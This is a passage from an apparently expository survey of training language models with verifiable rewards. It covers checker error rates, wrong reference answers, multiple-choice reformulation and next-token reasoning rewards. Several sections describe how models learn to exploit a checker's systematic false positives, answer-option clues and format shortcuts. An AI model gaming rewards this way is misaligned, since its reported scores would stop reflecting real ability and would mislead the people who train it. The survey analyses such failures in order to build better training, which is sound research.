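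In mathematics, a judge model can be worse than rules. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, trained four models on mathematics problems using each method. All four had a higher average score with rules. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, rose from 25.2% to 41.1% with rules but only to 29.6% with a judge. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 12.6% to 8.7% with the judge.

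### The cost of asking a model

A string comparison takes almost no compute, whereas a judge model has to process every rollout. Cen and colleagues trained on 150,000 Webscale-RL questions with 16 rollouts each, so one pass through the questions needed 2.4 million verdicts. The full set of 1.2 million questions would need over 19 million. They found their judge effective and stable but concede that it adds a "substantial extra inference cost" and has become a bottleneck for larger models and data sets. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), which proposes a reward that needs no checker, points out that a judge model also takes up memory throughout training.

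It takes less compute to apply the rules first and have a model check only the answers they reject. Cai and colleagues did this with TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter checker, and reduced compute further by sending it only a sample of the rejected answers. This method can recover correct answers that the rules rejected, but it cannot catch wrong answers that the rules accepted.

### The arithmetic of checker errors

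A checker can make two kinds of mistake. It accepts a wrong answer with probability $a$, the false-positive rate, and rejects a right one with probability $b$, the false-negative rate. If the model answers correctly with probability $p$, the share of its answers that earn a reward is

$$p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

A right answer earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$. With a perfect checker the difference between them would be 1, but here it is

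$$(1-b) - a = 1-a-b$$

If $a+b$ reaches 1, the verdicts carry no information. Beyond that point, wrong answers earn more than right ones.

If $a=0.05$ and $b=0.20$, the checker accepts one wrong answer in 20 and rejects one right answer in five. The difference in average reward between right and wrong answers then shrinks from 1 to 0.75. How much the mistakes matter also depends on how often the model is right.

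| Right answers | Rewarded answers | Share of rewarded answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.8% | 54% |
| 25% | 23.8% | 16% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 6% |
| 90% | 72.5% | Under 1% |

If the model answers a question correctly only 5% of the time, more than half the rewards go to wrong answers, because most answers are wrong and the checker accepts some of them by mistake. A low false-positive rate therefore matters most on hard questions. On easy questions, false negatives are the larger problem, since 20% of right answers receive no reward.

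The checker's mistakes also create reward differences within GRPO groups whose rollouts are all right or all wrong. If all eight rollouts in a group are right, this checker will reject at least one about 83% of the time. If all eight are wrong, it will accept at least one about 34% of the time. GRPO then reinforces whatever distinguishes the accepted rollouts from the rejected ones, which is unrelated to correctness.

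### Why systematic errors do more harm

If a checker's mistakes were random, the accepted and rejected rollouts in an all-wrong group would not differ consistently. Over many groups, updates that favoured a certain phrasing would tend to cancel out with updates that discouraged it. Training would be slower and noisier but would still move in the right direction on average, as long as $a+b$ was below 1.

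Real checkers usually make the same mistake repeatedly on the same kind of answer. Some are harmless. For example, a string match that always rejects "Tories" teaches the model to write "Conservatives". A false positive is more dangerous because it rewards a wrong answer, and training makes rewarded answers more common.

The false-positive rate can rise during training even if the checker doesn't change. Suppose 5% of a model's wrong answers share some feature that the checker always accepts, so $a$ starts at 0.05. Rollouts with the feature are rewarded even when they are wrong, so the model produces more of them. If the feature spreads to 90% of the wrong answers, $a$ becomes 0.90, and with $b$ still at 0.20, the difference in reward falls to −0.10. Wrong answers then get slightly more reward than right ones. Models can learn to exploit a judge model's mistakes in this way, so testing the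 judge on answers from before training may greatly underestimate its error rate.

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with systematic errors added to its rewards. The altered checker accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of right answers in the usual format but 45% of those in riskier formats, such as decimals or answers outside the required box. A fixed calculation on the text determined each error, so the same response to the same problem always got the same verdict. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after, even though right answers still earned more on average than wrong ones in every format. They did not run a comparison with random errors at the same rates, so it is unclear how much of the harm came from the pattern of the errors and how much from their number.

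### Correcting for a known error rate

If a developer can estimate the error rates, the training can allow for them. The more successful of two corrections that Cai and colleagues propose needs only the false-negative rate $b$. It gives every accepted rollout a weight of $b$ and every rejected one a weight of $b-1$. With $b=0.20$ and $a=0.05$, the average weights are:

- **Right answer:** $0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.20 \times (-0.80) = 0$
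- **Wrong answer:** $0.05 \times 0.20 + 0.95 \times (-0.80) = -0.75$

Training then makes wrong answers less likely and on average pushes right ones neither up nor down, so right answers become more likely relative to wrong ones. The weights replace GRPO's advantages. The formula for the advantages would cancel out a simple rescaling of the rewards.

With this correction, the model in the experiment on systematic errors reached 31.9%. The correction also helped when the errors came from a real rule-based checker. Cai and colleagues estimated $b$ from the appeals to TinyV, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B then reached 43.1%, compared with 41.1% for rules alone. When they used the appeals only to overturn rejections, the model reached 39.3%, so accepting correct answers that the rules had rejected did not by itself improve training.

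### When the reference answer is wrong

If the reference answer is wrong, even a perfect checker will reward answers that match it. The right answer always earns 0 and the wrong answer that matches the reference always earns 1, so the difference in reward is −1 when it should be 1.

A generated question can have a wrong reference answer, for example because the source text is mistaken or the question writer misread it. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that, before the grounding check, some of their question-answer pairs may contain errors or hallucinations.

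Ambiguity is harder to catch. A question writer might turn the Corn Laws passage into "What led Peel to repeal the Corn Laws?" with the reference answer "the failure of the Irish potato crop". The pair could pass a grounding check because the passage mentions the crop failure. But the passage says only that the failure hastened the decision, and it notes that historians disagree about its importance. A model that answered "his belief in free trade" would get no reward, although some historians would agree with it. Even the question with the answer "31 years" is somewhat ambiguous, since Parliament had regulated the grain trade long before 1815.

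Few large human audits cover questions generated from documents. The 95% figure from Chandak and colleagues measures only how often their reference answers match the source articles. The more thorough audits cover other kinds of data.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) began with mathematics answers that an earlier project had collected as wrong. Zhu and Kang looked at 20 and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original data set recorded only one. In other cases, the checker had rejected a correct answer because it was written in a different form. Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, and removed the 16.4% of supposedly wrong answers that matched one. They preferred to remove too many rather than too few, so a few of the removed answers may have been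 wrong after all.

Zhu and Kang also examined 600 training examples from BIRD, a collection of questions about databases, each with a query that should retrieve the answer. One person proposed corrections and another checked them. They corrected 372 examples, or 62%. The reference queries, which people had written, were unreliable even though a computer could reliably check a model's query against them by running both.

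### Training on deliberately wrong answers

A wrong reference answer affects training only if the model sometimes produces it. If the reference wrongly dates the repeal to 1746, a model that never writes 1746 will learn nothing from the question. If the reference is 1845, a more plausible mistake, some rollouts may match it, and training will then reinforce the error.

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared these two cases using 800 mathematics problems. For the first, they replaced correct answers with strings the model was very unlikely to write. For the second, they used wrong answers the model had just produced in its rollouts. The table gives Qwen3-4B's average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. Its average before training was 24.8.

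| Wrong reference answers | Wrong answers the model does not produce | Wrong answers the model produces |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

The second kind of error did more harm at every level, and at 90% it left the model worse than before training. From 30% to 70%, the two kinds differ by less than two points, a small gap for a training set of 800 problems. The difference is clearer on three benchmarks outside competition mathematics, where at 50% the model averaged 57.2 with the first kind of error and 49.1 with the second.

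Ma and colleagues filtered their generated questions by dropping those that Gemini always got wrong. This should remove most questions whose reference answer is one no sensible model would give. It will often keep questions whose reference answer reflects a common mistake, because Gemini will sometimes make the same mistake and be marked correct. Wrong reference answers of this second kind did more damage in the experiment.

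Training on wrong answers seems to do more harm than some earlier work suggested. In a 2025 experiment by Shao and colleagues, a model trained entirely on supposedly wrong answers scored within 5 percentage points of one trained on correct answers on the MATH-500 benchmark. But Zhu and Kang found that many of those supposedly wrong answers were right. When they removed the right answers and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest, the difference was 9 points. Models trained on wrong answers did no better than one rewarded for putting any answer in a box, so any improvement may have come from learning the format.

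Even 10% wrong answers lowered accuracy by 1.5 points compared with training on clean data, and the gap grew steadily to 9.8 points at 100%. The wrong answers had come from the same model before training, so it could easily reproduce them. Its average reward during training was about two and a half times as high as with correct answers. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as references, the model's accuracy fell below its starting level. This is a little surprising, since a model should seldom arrive at a random number, but perhaps the few rewards went to rollouts that guessed.

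Better algorithms did not make up for wrong reference answers. Zhu and Kang tested five alternatives to plain GRPO on training data in which half the answers were wrong. These included DAPO and the correction by Cai and colleagues, for which they supplied the true error rate. All five finished 3 to 7 points below plain GRPO trained on clean data. The correction relies on an average error rate, so it cannot identify which questions have the wrong answer.

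The BIRD examples contain mistakes that people made naturally. Zhu and Kang trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on the 600 original examples and on the corrected versions. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the originals than on the corrected versions. These models are far larger than most models in experiments on text-derived questions, so size alone does not seem to protect a model from bad references.

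Yang and colleagues had more success with replacing suspect references during training. Their method replaces a reference with the most common answer among the model's rollouts if that answer has become more frequent over several passes through the data and has usually been the most common one before. With half the references wrong, this raised the mathematics average from 35.5 to 41.9 when the wrong references were errors the model produces, and from 36.1 to 44.9 when they were errors it does not produce. Over 90% of the answers the method selected were correct.

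The method may be a poor fit for questions made from documents. The mathematical argument for it assumes that the model is initially more likely to give the right answer than an incorrect reference answer. But documents are most useful as a source of answers to questions the model usually gets wrong. On those questions, a majority vote could replace a correct answer from the document with the model's mistake.

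## Turning text into multiple-choice questions

A multiple-choice question avoids most of the problems of checking free-form answers, because the checker only has to compare letters, even when the right option is a full sentence, an equation or several lines of code. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Lu and colleagues at NVIDIA presented Golden Goose, which makes such questions from material that other RLVR projects had discarded as uncheckable. A language model hides an important step in a text and writes wrong alternatives to it, and the model in training has to pick out the original.

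### From a passage to nine options

Lu and colleagues give GPT-5 a text and ask it to choose several consecutive steps that matter to the reasoning, replace them with a blank, and write at least ten distractors. The distractors should be wrong but plausible, and should resemble the hidden text in style and length. The model being trained then sees the text with the blank and nine options in random order. It gets a reward of 1 for choosing the original and 0 otherwise.

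In the Corn Laws passage, GPT-5 might hide the sentence about the potato crop. The gap would fall just before "Historians disagree about how much the famine mattered", and the nine options might include these four:

- **A.** The failure of the Irish potato crop in 1845 had hastened the decision because the duties made it harder to bring cheap grain into a country that was short of food.
- **B.** The failure of the Irish potato crop in 1845 had delayed the decision because the duties paid for relief in a country that was short of food.
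- **C.** A record Irish harvest in 1845 had hastened the decision because farmers no longer needed the duties to protect them from cheap foreign grain.
- **D.** The campaign of the Anti-Corn Law League had hastened the decision because it persuaded many voters that the duties kept the price of bread up.

Option A is the original. To choose it over B, a model has to work out what a tax on imported grain does during a food shortage. A short-answer question about the same sentence could test for the name of the crop but hardly for this explanation.

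The other two options show how such a question can go wrong. A model can reject C without knowing any history, because the sentence after the gap mentions a famine. D is arguably true, since according to the passage some historians give more weight to the League. It is marked wrong only because the original text had a different sentence in the gap. A model that chose D for good reasons would get no reward, as would happen if the reference answer were wrong.

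GPT-5 could also hide the closing advice about winning over a party before a crisis. The model would pick the missing sentence from nine options, so its answer would be as easy to mark as a date. The model would earn the reward for recognising the author's advice, whether or not the advice is good.

### Where the questions came from

The main data set, GooseReason-0.7M, has over 700,000 questions in mathematics, programming and science. Lu and colleagues made it from existing collections of questions and answers, although they describe the method as a way to use internet text. The mathematics comes from the Art of Problem Solving forum and includes many proofs. The science comes from the textbook questions in MegaScience. The programming problems come from a part of rStar-Coder that had no working test cases. A language model had written both the problems and the solutions.

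The hidden text is therefore usually part of a worked solution. One question asks what happens when ammonia is added to copper sulphate solution, and GPT-5 hid the equation in which ammonia reacts with water to produce hydroxide ions. Identifying the missing equation tests some chemistry, but the fact that ammonia generates hydroxide appears earlier in the worked solution, and the next equation uses hydroxide. Of the four options Lu and colleagues print, only the correct one has hydroxide among its products.

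Lu and colleagues used raw web pages only for a separate set of about 180,000 questions on cybersecurity. GPT-5 first extracted or summarised a useful passage of roughly 100 to 600 words, or returned nothing if the page had none. Some of the hidden passages were easy to infer from the surrounding text, so the team dropped every question that the model being trained answered correctly in all 16 attempts. They considered GPT-5's questions from the other collections good enough without this filter. They do not report a human audit of the distractors in either set.

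### Why Lu and colleagues chose nine options

The model could instead write the missing steps itself, and a judge model could compare them with the original. Lu and colleagues tried this with ProRL-1.5B-v2, the small, heavily trained model that had stopped learning from its old questions. It failed every time on over 83% of the mathematics questions. They attributed this largely to poor instruction following, as the model tended to ignore the gap and solve the whole problem from the beginning. The 83% may therefore reflect this model's poor instruction following more than the difficulty of the task.

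With three options, most of the questions became too easy because the model looked for flaws in the two distractors instead of working out the missing step. Ruling out eight distractors takes longer, and the model had a limited number of tokens. With nine options, it answered over 70% of the questions correctly in some of its 16 attempts and incorrectly in others. The new data gave ProRL-1.5B-v2 more than 450,000 questions that were usable by this measure, about 13 times as many as it had left in its old training mix.

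### How guessing affects the count

A model can produce a mixture of right and wrong answers without understanding the question at all. If it picks one of $n$ options at random in each of 16 rollouts, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1 - \left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^{16} - \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{16}$$

| Options | Chance of a right guess | Average right guesses in 16 | Chance of a mixed group |
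|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 8.0 | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 33% | 5.3 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 25% | 4.0 | 99.0% |
| 9 | 11% | 1.8 | 84.8% |

If a model guessed blindly at every nine-option question, about 85% of them would therefore count as "usable", more than the 70% that Lu and colleagues measured. The real model was clearly not guessing at everything, since it got many questions right every time. With three options, random guesses would almost never all be right, so those questions must have contained something it could use. But a mixed group does not prove that the model can learn anything from a question, and the 450,000 probably include many questions on which it was partly or wholly guessing.

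Guessing also reduces the share of rewards that go to worked-out answers. Suppose a model works out the answer in 10% of its attempts and guesses in the rest. Lucky guesses then earn three quarters of all rewards with three options and half with nine. If the guesses are random, the rewarded ones have nothing in common, so their effects on the model tend to cancel out over many questions. They slow training without biasing it. Systematic shortcuts are more harmful because they earn rewards consistently.

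### Weak and strong distractors

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, separate the two effects. They write the chance that a rollout with faulty reasoning still ends on the right option as

$$(1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight of random guessing, $n$ is the number of options, and $s$ is the chance that faulty reasoning leads to the right option for some other reason, such as obviously absurd distractors. Adding options reduces only the second term, while better distractors reduce $s$.

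For a model with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $s = 0.6$, faulty reasoning earns a reward 47% of the time with three options and 36% of the time with nine. Keeping three options but making the distractors tempting enough to lower $s$ to 0.1 reduces the rate to 22%, so in this example improving the two distractors helps more than adding six more.

Guo and colleagues tested both factors by training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B on versions of MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options. They measured the strength of a distractor by having a model attempt each question repeatedly and counting how often it chose that distractor. The table gives accuracy on questions with ten options.

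| Training questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Two options, weakest distractor | 49.4 | 39.9 |
| Two options, random distractor | 52.4 | 46.7 |
| Two options, strongest distractor | 53.2 | 47.0 |
| Two options, plus eight that the model wrote itself | 56.1 | 50.7 |
| Ten original options | 58.6 | 50.1 |

Weak distractors performed worst, with Qwen2-7B scoring almost seven points lower than with random ones. The strongest distractors improved on random ones by less than a point. The experiment is therefore better evidence for avoiding weak distractors than for searching for the best ones.

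A distractor also must be able to mislead the particular model being trained. When Guo and colleagues picked the distractors that most often misled DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, both small models did slightly worse than with random ones. GPT-5 writes the distractors for Golden Goose without seeing the trained model's mistakes, so some may be errors that model would never make. Guo and colleagues propose repeatedly rewriting the distractors to remove the easy ones, and the model being trained can do this rewriting itself. On four medical benchmarks, the rewriting raised average accuracy from 39.4% to 42.6% for Qwen2-7B and from 48.6% to 51.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

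Guo and colleagues found that the number of options in training mattered mainly relative to the number in the test. They trained models on questions with two, four, six, eight or ten options and tested each model on all five formats. The models generally did best when the two numbers matched and worse as the gap grew, and too few options in training usually did more harm than too many. The researchers suggest that training adapts a model to a certain number of choices. If so, part of any gain on a multiple-choice benchmark may come from practice with the format.

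### Answering from the options alone

Sometimes a model can find the right option without the passage because of differences between the options. A medical question in *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* by Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) has this flaw. Their method also hides part of a text and offers nine options. In this question, the passage is about a class of cancer drugs that can cause serious immune reactions. Each option names a different disease, and the right one is pneumonia.

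Seven of the eight wrong options have no verb in their first clause. One of them, for example, describes colitis and calls it "another potential toxicity" but leaves out the word "is". The right option is a grammatical sentence, so a reader with no medical knowledge and no passage could discard those seven and guess between the remaining two.

The passage has a second shortcut. According to the sentence after the gap, drug-induced pneumonia "may also arise from" older kinds of chemotherapy, and the word "also" suggests that the missing sentence was about pneumonia. Inferring this requires careful reading, which is a useful skill, but no medical knowledge.

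This single question does not show how common such flaws are. A simple test would be to give a model the options without the passage and see whether it is right more often than the one time in nine expected from guessing. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Park and colleagues report such a test. Guo and colleagues mention a related failure in Med-RLVR, an earlier project in which a model trained on medical multiple-choice questions learned to skip the reasoning and answer straight away.

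Filtering by difficulty does not solve the problem. A filter that drops questions the model always answers correctly will keep a question where the model uses the clue in 12 of 16 attempts. GRPO will then reinforce those 12 attempts, and the model will get better at using such clues.

A second model can check the questions before training. *GoLongRL* (Lv, Mei and colleagues, 2026) did this for questions about books, research papers and long conversations, which the model being trained can read while answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each question against its source document and rejected the question if the text did not clearly support the answer, or if a distractor was implausible or could also be right. Smaller models then attempted the remaining questions, and the team dropped those that a 30-billion-parameter model answered correctly at most once in eight attempts, reasoning that the reference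 answers were probably wrong.

That threshold is low for questions with four options, because guessing gets a quarter right on average. A model that guessed would get at least two of eight right about 63% of the time, so many unanswerable questions could pass. The threshold works better when the reference answer is wrong but the model consistently chooses the right one, because the model then scores close to zero.

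### Removing the options instead

Other developers have responded to guessing by getting rid of multiple-choice questions. For UloRL, Du and colleagues converted multiple-choice questions, true-or-false questions, and proofs into short-answer questions to keep the model from guessing correctly without understanding the problem. According to Guo and colleagues, the developers of two large reasoning models, Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5, also converted such questions or left them out.

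Converting multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones almost eliminates lucky guesses, but it makes the answers hard to check again. The question with the missing potato-crop sentence might become "Why did the Irish crop failure hasten the repeal of the Corn Laws?" A judge model would then have to determine how much of the explanation an answer needs. Du and colleagues avoid this problem by shortening the reference answers and deleting questions whose answers remain too long. That would remove most of the long explanations and proofs that Lu and colleagues set out to use.

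Some questions also stop making sense without their options. Nemotron-CrossThink, another training project, therefore converted only suitable questions and dropped those of the form "Which of the following...?" Guo and colleagues add that rewriting can change a question's meaning and discards distractors in which experts have recorded common misconceptions. Du and colleagues do not compare training with and without the conversion, so their results cannot show whether it helped.

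### Results in mathematics, programming and science

Lu and colleagues took two models that had stopped improving on their old questions and continued training them, either on those questions alone or with GooseReason added. The table shows the change in average score, in percentage points.

| Model and training questions | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, old questions only | +0.63 | +0.95 | +0.13 |
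| 1.5B, GooseReason added | +2.71 | +2.12 | +3.48 |
| 4B, old questions only | −1.29 | +0.43 | −1.52 |
| 4B, GooseReason added | +2.18 | +2.24 | +2.40 |

The 4-billion-parameter model gained an average of 2.27 points across the three subjects with the new questions and lost an average of 0.79 without them. With them, it improved in mathematics and programming even though the benchmarks there require it to write out an answer or a program, so practice with multiple-choice questions seems to have helped with tasks that offer no options.

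The science figures are weaker evidence, although they include the largest gain. They come only from GPQA Diamond, which has 198 four-option questions. The smaller model's gain of 3.48 points equals about seven questions, and some of that gain may come from better multiple-choice technique. This benchmark also makes up a third of the 4B model's average.

The comparison for the 4B model is not quite even because the model trained for 270 further steps with the new questions but only 156 with the old ones alone. More steps on the old questions would probably not have closed the gap, since the scores in mathematics and science were already falling. In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues trained the original 4B model for 200 steps with and without the new questions, and the version with them did consistently better at the same number of steps.

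They also report that the benefits extended to logic puzzles, which GooseReason does not contain. The 4B model's score on these puzzles rose from 80.1 to 81.3, but it rose to 81.1 with the old questions alone, so the new questions contributed almost nothing.

For another comparison, Lu and colleagues tested a version of the 1.5B model that had trained for a similar amount of compute on problems from RLVE, a collection of programs that generate new problems automatically. The model did very well in mathematics but improved by only 0.62 points in science, which fits their doubts about generators outside mathematics and code.

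### Results in cybersecurity

Lu and colleagues began with raw web pages only in the cybersecurity experiment. They trained the original Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 100 steps on the 180,000 questions and tested it on three multiple-choice benchmarks.

| | CTI-MCQ | CyberMetric | SecEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.44 | 89.78 | 70.44 | 74.55 |
| After training | 73.79 | 92.05 | 71.14 | 78.99 |
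| Gain | 10.35 | 2.27 | 0.70 | 4.44 |

More than three quarters of the average gain comes from CTI-MCQ, which tests knowledge of threats and how analysts describe them. On SecEval, which covers software and network security more broadly, the model hardly improved. Either the web pages covered CTI-MCQ's subject particularly well or the training questions resembled its format. Lu and colleagues do not report removing questions that overlapped with the benchmarks, a step Cen and colleagues took for Webscale-RL.

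Lu and colleagues compare the result with Llama-Primus, a family of specialised models trained on the same web pages. The best of these scored 67.93, only 1.44 points above its general starting model. But Qwen3-4B-Instruct already led the best Llama-Primus model by more than six points before any cybersecurity training, so the new questions account for less than half of its final lead. Comparing Qwen's gain of 4.44 points with Llama-Primus's 1.44 is fairer, though the starting models differ.

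### The same questions in two languages

Park and colleagues, at NAVER Cloud and the Korean university KAIST, extended the method to languages with little specialist text. They made nine-option questions from English documents on medicine and cybersecurity, then translated the questions into Korean. They also translated the cybersecurity questions into Swahili, Hindi and Japanese.

Their pipeline divides GPT-5's task into smaller steps and uses GPT-OSS-120B, an open model. The model first extracts a passage and copies out the part to hide. A program confirms that this text occurs in the passage before removing it, and the model then writes eight distractors. The check prevents the right option from being a loose paraphrase. But the program searches the extracted passage, not the original document, so it cannot catch mistakes the model made during extraction.

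The pipeline produced 207,048 questions on cybersecurity and 158,714 on medicine. Park and colleagues then removed the questions that the models they planned to train answered correctly in all eight attempts, and those that drew the shortest responses. This left between 21% and 32% of the questions, depending on the subject and the model.

They trained 3-billion-parameter models on several versions of the remaining questions. Some versions were entirely in English or entirely in the target language. Others mixed the two languages within a question, which linguists call code-switching, either by pairing a passage in one language with options in the other (such as an English passage with Korean options) or by translating parts of the passage.

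Every model trained on general questions in science and mathematics and on instructions. Without these, training on the nine-option questions was less stable, and Park and colleagues were concerned that the model would overfit to the format. One comparison model trained on the general questions alone, so comparing it with the others shows what the questions made from text added. The table gives average accuracy in the target language.

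| Test | General questions only | Plus English | Plus target language | Plus both, in separate questions | Plus code-switched set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean cybersecurity | 50.2 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
| Hindi cybersecurity | 51.3 | 58.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 | 61.5 |
| Japanese cybersecurity | 59.2 | 59.9 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 61.8 |
| Swahili cybersecurity | 40.6 | 40.9 | 42.0 | 41.3 | 42.8 |
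| Korean medicine (Qwen2.5-3B) | 35.0 | 35.0 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 35.9 |
| Korean medicine (Llama-3.2-3B) | 22.7 | 26.6 | 26.3 | 27.8 | 28.3 |

The code-switched set, which also included questions in a single language, had the best average in every row, beating the next best version by half a point to three points. Park and colleagues repeated only the Korean cybersecurity experiment with different random seeds. Over three runs, the code-switched set averaged 61.5 and the Korean-only set 58.7, with little variation between runs. The leads of a point or less in medicine are less certain.

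The gain from the questions themselves varied much more than the gain from mixing languages. English questions on medicine raised Llama-3.2-3B's Korean score by almost four points but did not improve Qwen2.5-3B's. In cybersecurity, the English questions added 7.6 points in Hindi but only 0.4 in Swahili. A model probably has to understand a language reasonably well before it can apply what it learned in English to that language.

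Mixing languages within the passage helped more than mixing them between the passage and the options. In Korean cybersecurity, adding questions with mixed passages to the bilingual set raised the average from 55.8 to 59.4, while adding those with mismatched options raised it to 56.3. The model trained on the full code-switched set was also more consistent, answering 34.8% of the questions correctly in both English and Korean, compared with 28.1% for the model trained on English questions.

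The tests were all multiple-choice, as in Golden Goose's cybersecurity experiment. Park and colleagues had to machine-translate the cybersecurity benchmarks, but two of the three Korean medical benchmarks were originally written in Korean.

### Choosing the better of two responses

Requests for stories or advice have no single right answer, so there is no source text to hide. In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) took about 20,000 examples from data sets that record which of two responses to a request was preferred. They showed the model both responses in random order and asked it which was better. A rule then checked whether the letter it chose matched the recorded preference.

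For example, a request might ask for a speech defending Peel's decision to split his party. Two speeches could both be accurate and persuasive, and the preferred one might simply be longer or more polite. A program can verify that the model chose the speech labelled as preferred, but not that this speech is better. Nobody has to judge the speeches during training because a person or another model already did, and any bias in that judgement becomes part of the reference answer.

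The selection of questions may make this worse. Zhang and colleagues dropped questions that the model answered correctly more than 85% of the time but kept those it always got wrong. Some of these will be hard, but others may have questionable labels. Each question also has only two options, so guessing earns a reward half the time.

Training only on these questions made the model's responses much shorter. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues added about 1,000 ordinary requests and used a reward model to score the model's full responses. They gave this part of the training a weight of 0.1. The method therefore still needs a learned reward model, though for far fewer requests than usual.

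They compared it with training on about 20,000 requests using the reward model alone. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks of conversation, creative writing and instruction following.

| Model | Before training | Reward model only | Multiple choice plus reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.7 | 37.5 | 40.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29.0 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
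| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.4 | 37.9 | 38.4 |

The first two models, which already reasoned at length before answering, gained more than the third, which did not reason this way. Almost half of the first model's 3.3-point lead over training with the reward model alone comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, where it scored 39.4 instead of 28.8. Judge models score most of these benchmarks, and their preferences may resemble those in the training data. If so, a higher score could mean that the model has learned to match those preferences. Zhang and colleagues found that the responses were about as long as those from reward-model training, so length alone does not explain the gain.

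They also used the same pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. This raised the first model's average only to 33.8. The 7-point difference may mean that reasoning about which response is better teaches a model more than imitating the better one, but it could also come partly from the 1,000 requests scored by the reward model, which the DPO run did not include.

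## Predicting the next token or sentence and comparing it with the text

The methods described so far need a language model or a person to write questions or choose between responses. A text can also serve as a question without rewriting if the model being trained has to predict how it continues. Almost every position in every document then becomes a question, with the text that follows as the reference answer.

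### Reasoning before each token

In ordinary pretraining, a model gives every possible next token a probability, and training raises the probability of the real one. In June 2025, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft Research, Peking University and Tsinghua University introduced Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), in which the model writes out some reasoning before predicting the next token. The model makes eight attempts at each position, and GRPO reinforces those whose prediction matches the text.

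Suppose a program cuts the Corn Laws passage after "the prime minister Sir Robert Peel, needed". The text continues with "opposition votes to pass it". A model could reason that most of Peel's party had voted against repeal, so the votes must have come from the other side, and predict "opposition".

Dong and colleagues check the prediction with a rule they call prefix matching:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y = x[1:l] \text{ and } l \in L \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

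Here $y$ is the prediction and $x$ the real continuation, both written as bytes. The prediction is $l$ bytes long, and $L$ is the set of byte lengths at which a token of the real text ends. The prediction must therefore match the start of the real text byte for byte and stop where a token ends. Comparing bytes lets the rule handle predictions several tokens long. If "opposition" and "votes" are one token each, including the space before them, the rule works as follows.

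| Prediction | Reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| " opposition" | 1 | Matches the first token |
| " opposition votes" | 1 | Matches the first two tokens |
| " opposition vote" | 0 | Stops in the middle of a token |
| "opposition" | 0 | Lacks the space that comes first in the text |
| " Whig votes" | 0 | Names the party that was in opposition, but in other words |

A longer prediction gets no more reward than a single correct token and is more likely to be wrong, so the reward doesn't encourage longer predictions. Dong and colleagues also tried a reward for the first token alone and rewards that gave partial credit for wrong tokens to which the model gave a high probability. These alternatives worked about as well.

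### Filtering out the easy tokens

After "the prime minister Sir Robert", almost any model will predict "Peel". All eight rollouts would be right, and GRPO would learn nothing from them. Dong and colleagues therefore had a small model with 1.5 billion parameters read the texts first and measured its uncertainty at each position by the entropy of its 16 most probable next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

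Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. With natural logarithms, two tokens at 98% and 2% give an entropy of 0.10, while three at 40%, 35% and 25% give 1.08. Training skipped positions where the entropy was below a threshold.

A small model's prediction can be uncertain because the next token takes reasoning to work out, as after "17 × 24 =", or because the text could continue in several ways. After "Historians disagree about", for example, the author could have written "how", "why" or "the", and reasoning can't determine which. The entropy may be the same in both cases, so the filter keeps both.

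### What RPT trained on

Despite its name, RPT started with a trained model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 14 billion parameters and had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The text came from OmniMATH, a collection of 4,428 competition problems with their solutions, rather than from the web. Dong and colleagues acknowledge both limits and leave general text and ordinary base models to future work.

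The main run had 1,000 updates, each with 256 positions and eight rollouts per position. It therefore used about two million rollouts, each up to 8,192 tokens long, to predict about 256,000 tokens. Ordinary training, by contrast, predicts every token of a passage in parallel.

Few of the early rollouts can have been useful. With the prompt that Dong and colleagues used, the untrained model predicted the right token 3% of the time, and at least one of eight attempts was right only 8.5% of the time. At the start, more than 90% of the groups of eight would therefore have contained only wrong answers and given no training signal. Rewording the prompt raised the second figure to 19%, which suggests that the model had partly misunderstood the task. From step 500, the team used DAPO's dynamic sampling to replace the groups without a signal.

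### How much better the predictions became

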